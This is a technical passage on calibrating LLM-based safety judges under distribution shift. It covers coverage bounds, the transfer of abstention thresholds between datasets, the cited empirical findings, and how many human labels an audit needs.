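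This bound is useful for slow drift. Suppose the calibration cases come evenly from the last ten weeks, and the distribution of prompts moves by a distance of 0.01 each week. With equal weights, the loss is at most about 11 percentage points. Using only the last two weeks lowers that limit to 3 points but discards four fifths of the labels.

When the distribution changes abruptly, coverage falls by at most the distance between the old and new distributions. If detailed answers rise from 20% to 36% of safe responses, this distance is 0.155, so a 95% guarantee falls to 79.5%. The actual loss can be far smaller. In this example, prediction sets that repeat the invented judge's verdicts would still cover 94.9% of the human labels.

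The same distance bounds a small unsafe rate too loosely to be useful. At a distance of 0.155, a rate of 3% could rise to as much as 18.5%. Keeping the possible change below half a percentage point would require showing that the distance between the two distributions is below 0.005, which is unrealistic for free text.

### What happens when a threshold moves to new data

Badshah and colleagues tested how well their abstention threshold for judges carries over between benchmarks. The thresholds met a 10% limit on errors among accepted verdicts when the benchmarks were similarly difficult. When they calibrated on an easier benchmark and tested on a harder one, the error rate reached 20%. In the other direction it was 3.5% to 6.7%, so the judge abstained more often than necessary. They advise recalibrating on the new distribution whenever possible.

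Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found a more consistent failure. Conformal risk control chooses a confidence threshold to keep the error rate among a system's released answers below a limit. With thresholds calibrated on one dataset, the error rate exceeded a 10% limit on 14 of 16 transfers to another dataset. A method that adjusts the threshold in response to errors in released answers also failed on 14 of 16, at every adjustment speed tested.

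These results are less general than the number of transfers suggests, because the transfers reused three pairs of datasets with different models and covered only entity extraction and factual questions. On every new dataset, the model's error without abstention was between 40% and 84%. Kotte proves that a method with base error μ and error limit α must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases, which is 33% to 82% here. A threshold from an easier dataset was very unlikely to make the model abstain that often. The invented judge has an error rate of 3.2%, below a typical limit of 5%, so a similar shift might do much less damage.

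One method stayed within the limit on all 16 transfers. It monitors errors and abstains whenever it cannot certify the answers it would release, but it needs the correct answer even when it abstains. For a safety judge, that would require human labels on every response, and the evaluator could then calculate the unsafe rate without the judge.

### Auditing each distribution

Having humans label a new random sample of the responses under evaluation is the most dependable repair, because it restores exchangeability whatever has changed. It also removes the need to show that the judge's old error rates still apply, which can take more labels than the new sample. For example, detecting a rise in the false-flag rate from 3% to 5% with 80% probability takes about 1,500 safe responses from each distribution. Human labels on 1,500 new random responses would estimate an unsafe rate of 3% to within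 0.9 points.

A small sample from the new distribution can still help. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied judges that report the probability that an answer is correct, across 1,176 transfers between tasks. They compared an adjustment to these probabilities learned from another task with one fitted on 16 labels from the new task. The adjustment learned from another task had a "harm rate" of 34%, apparently meaning that it made the probabilities worse in that share of transfers. The rate was 9% for the adjustment fitted on the 16 labels. The difference in the judge's accuracy between tasks poorly predicted which adjustments would carry over.

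Sixteen labels would be too few for a safety evaluation, because at an unsafe rate of 3%, a random sample of 16 responses contains no unsafe response 61% of the time.

The number of labels needed depends on how many separate rates the evaluator wants to publish. Auditing 400 responses, as in the running example, for each combination of five attacks and four models would take 8,000 labels. If the evaluator only needs one rate for a fixed mix of those attacks and models, one audit of 400 responses drawn from the whole mix is enough, but it would contain only about 20 responses from each combination.
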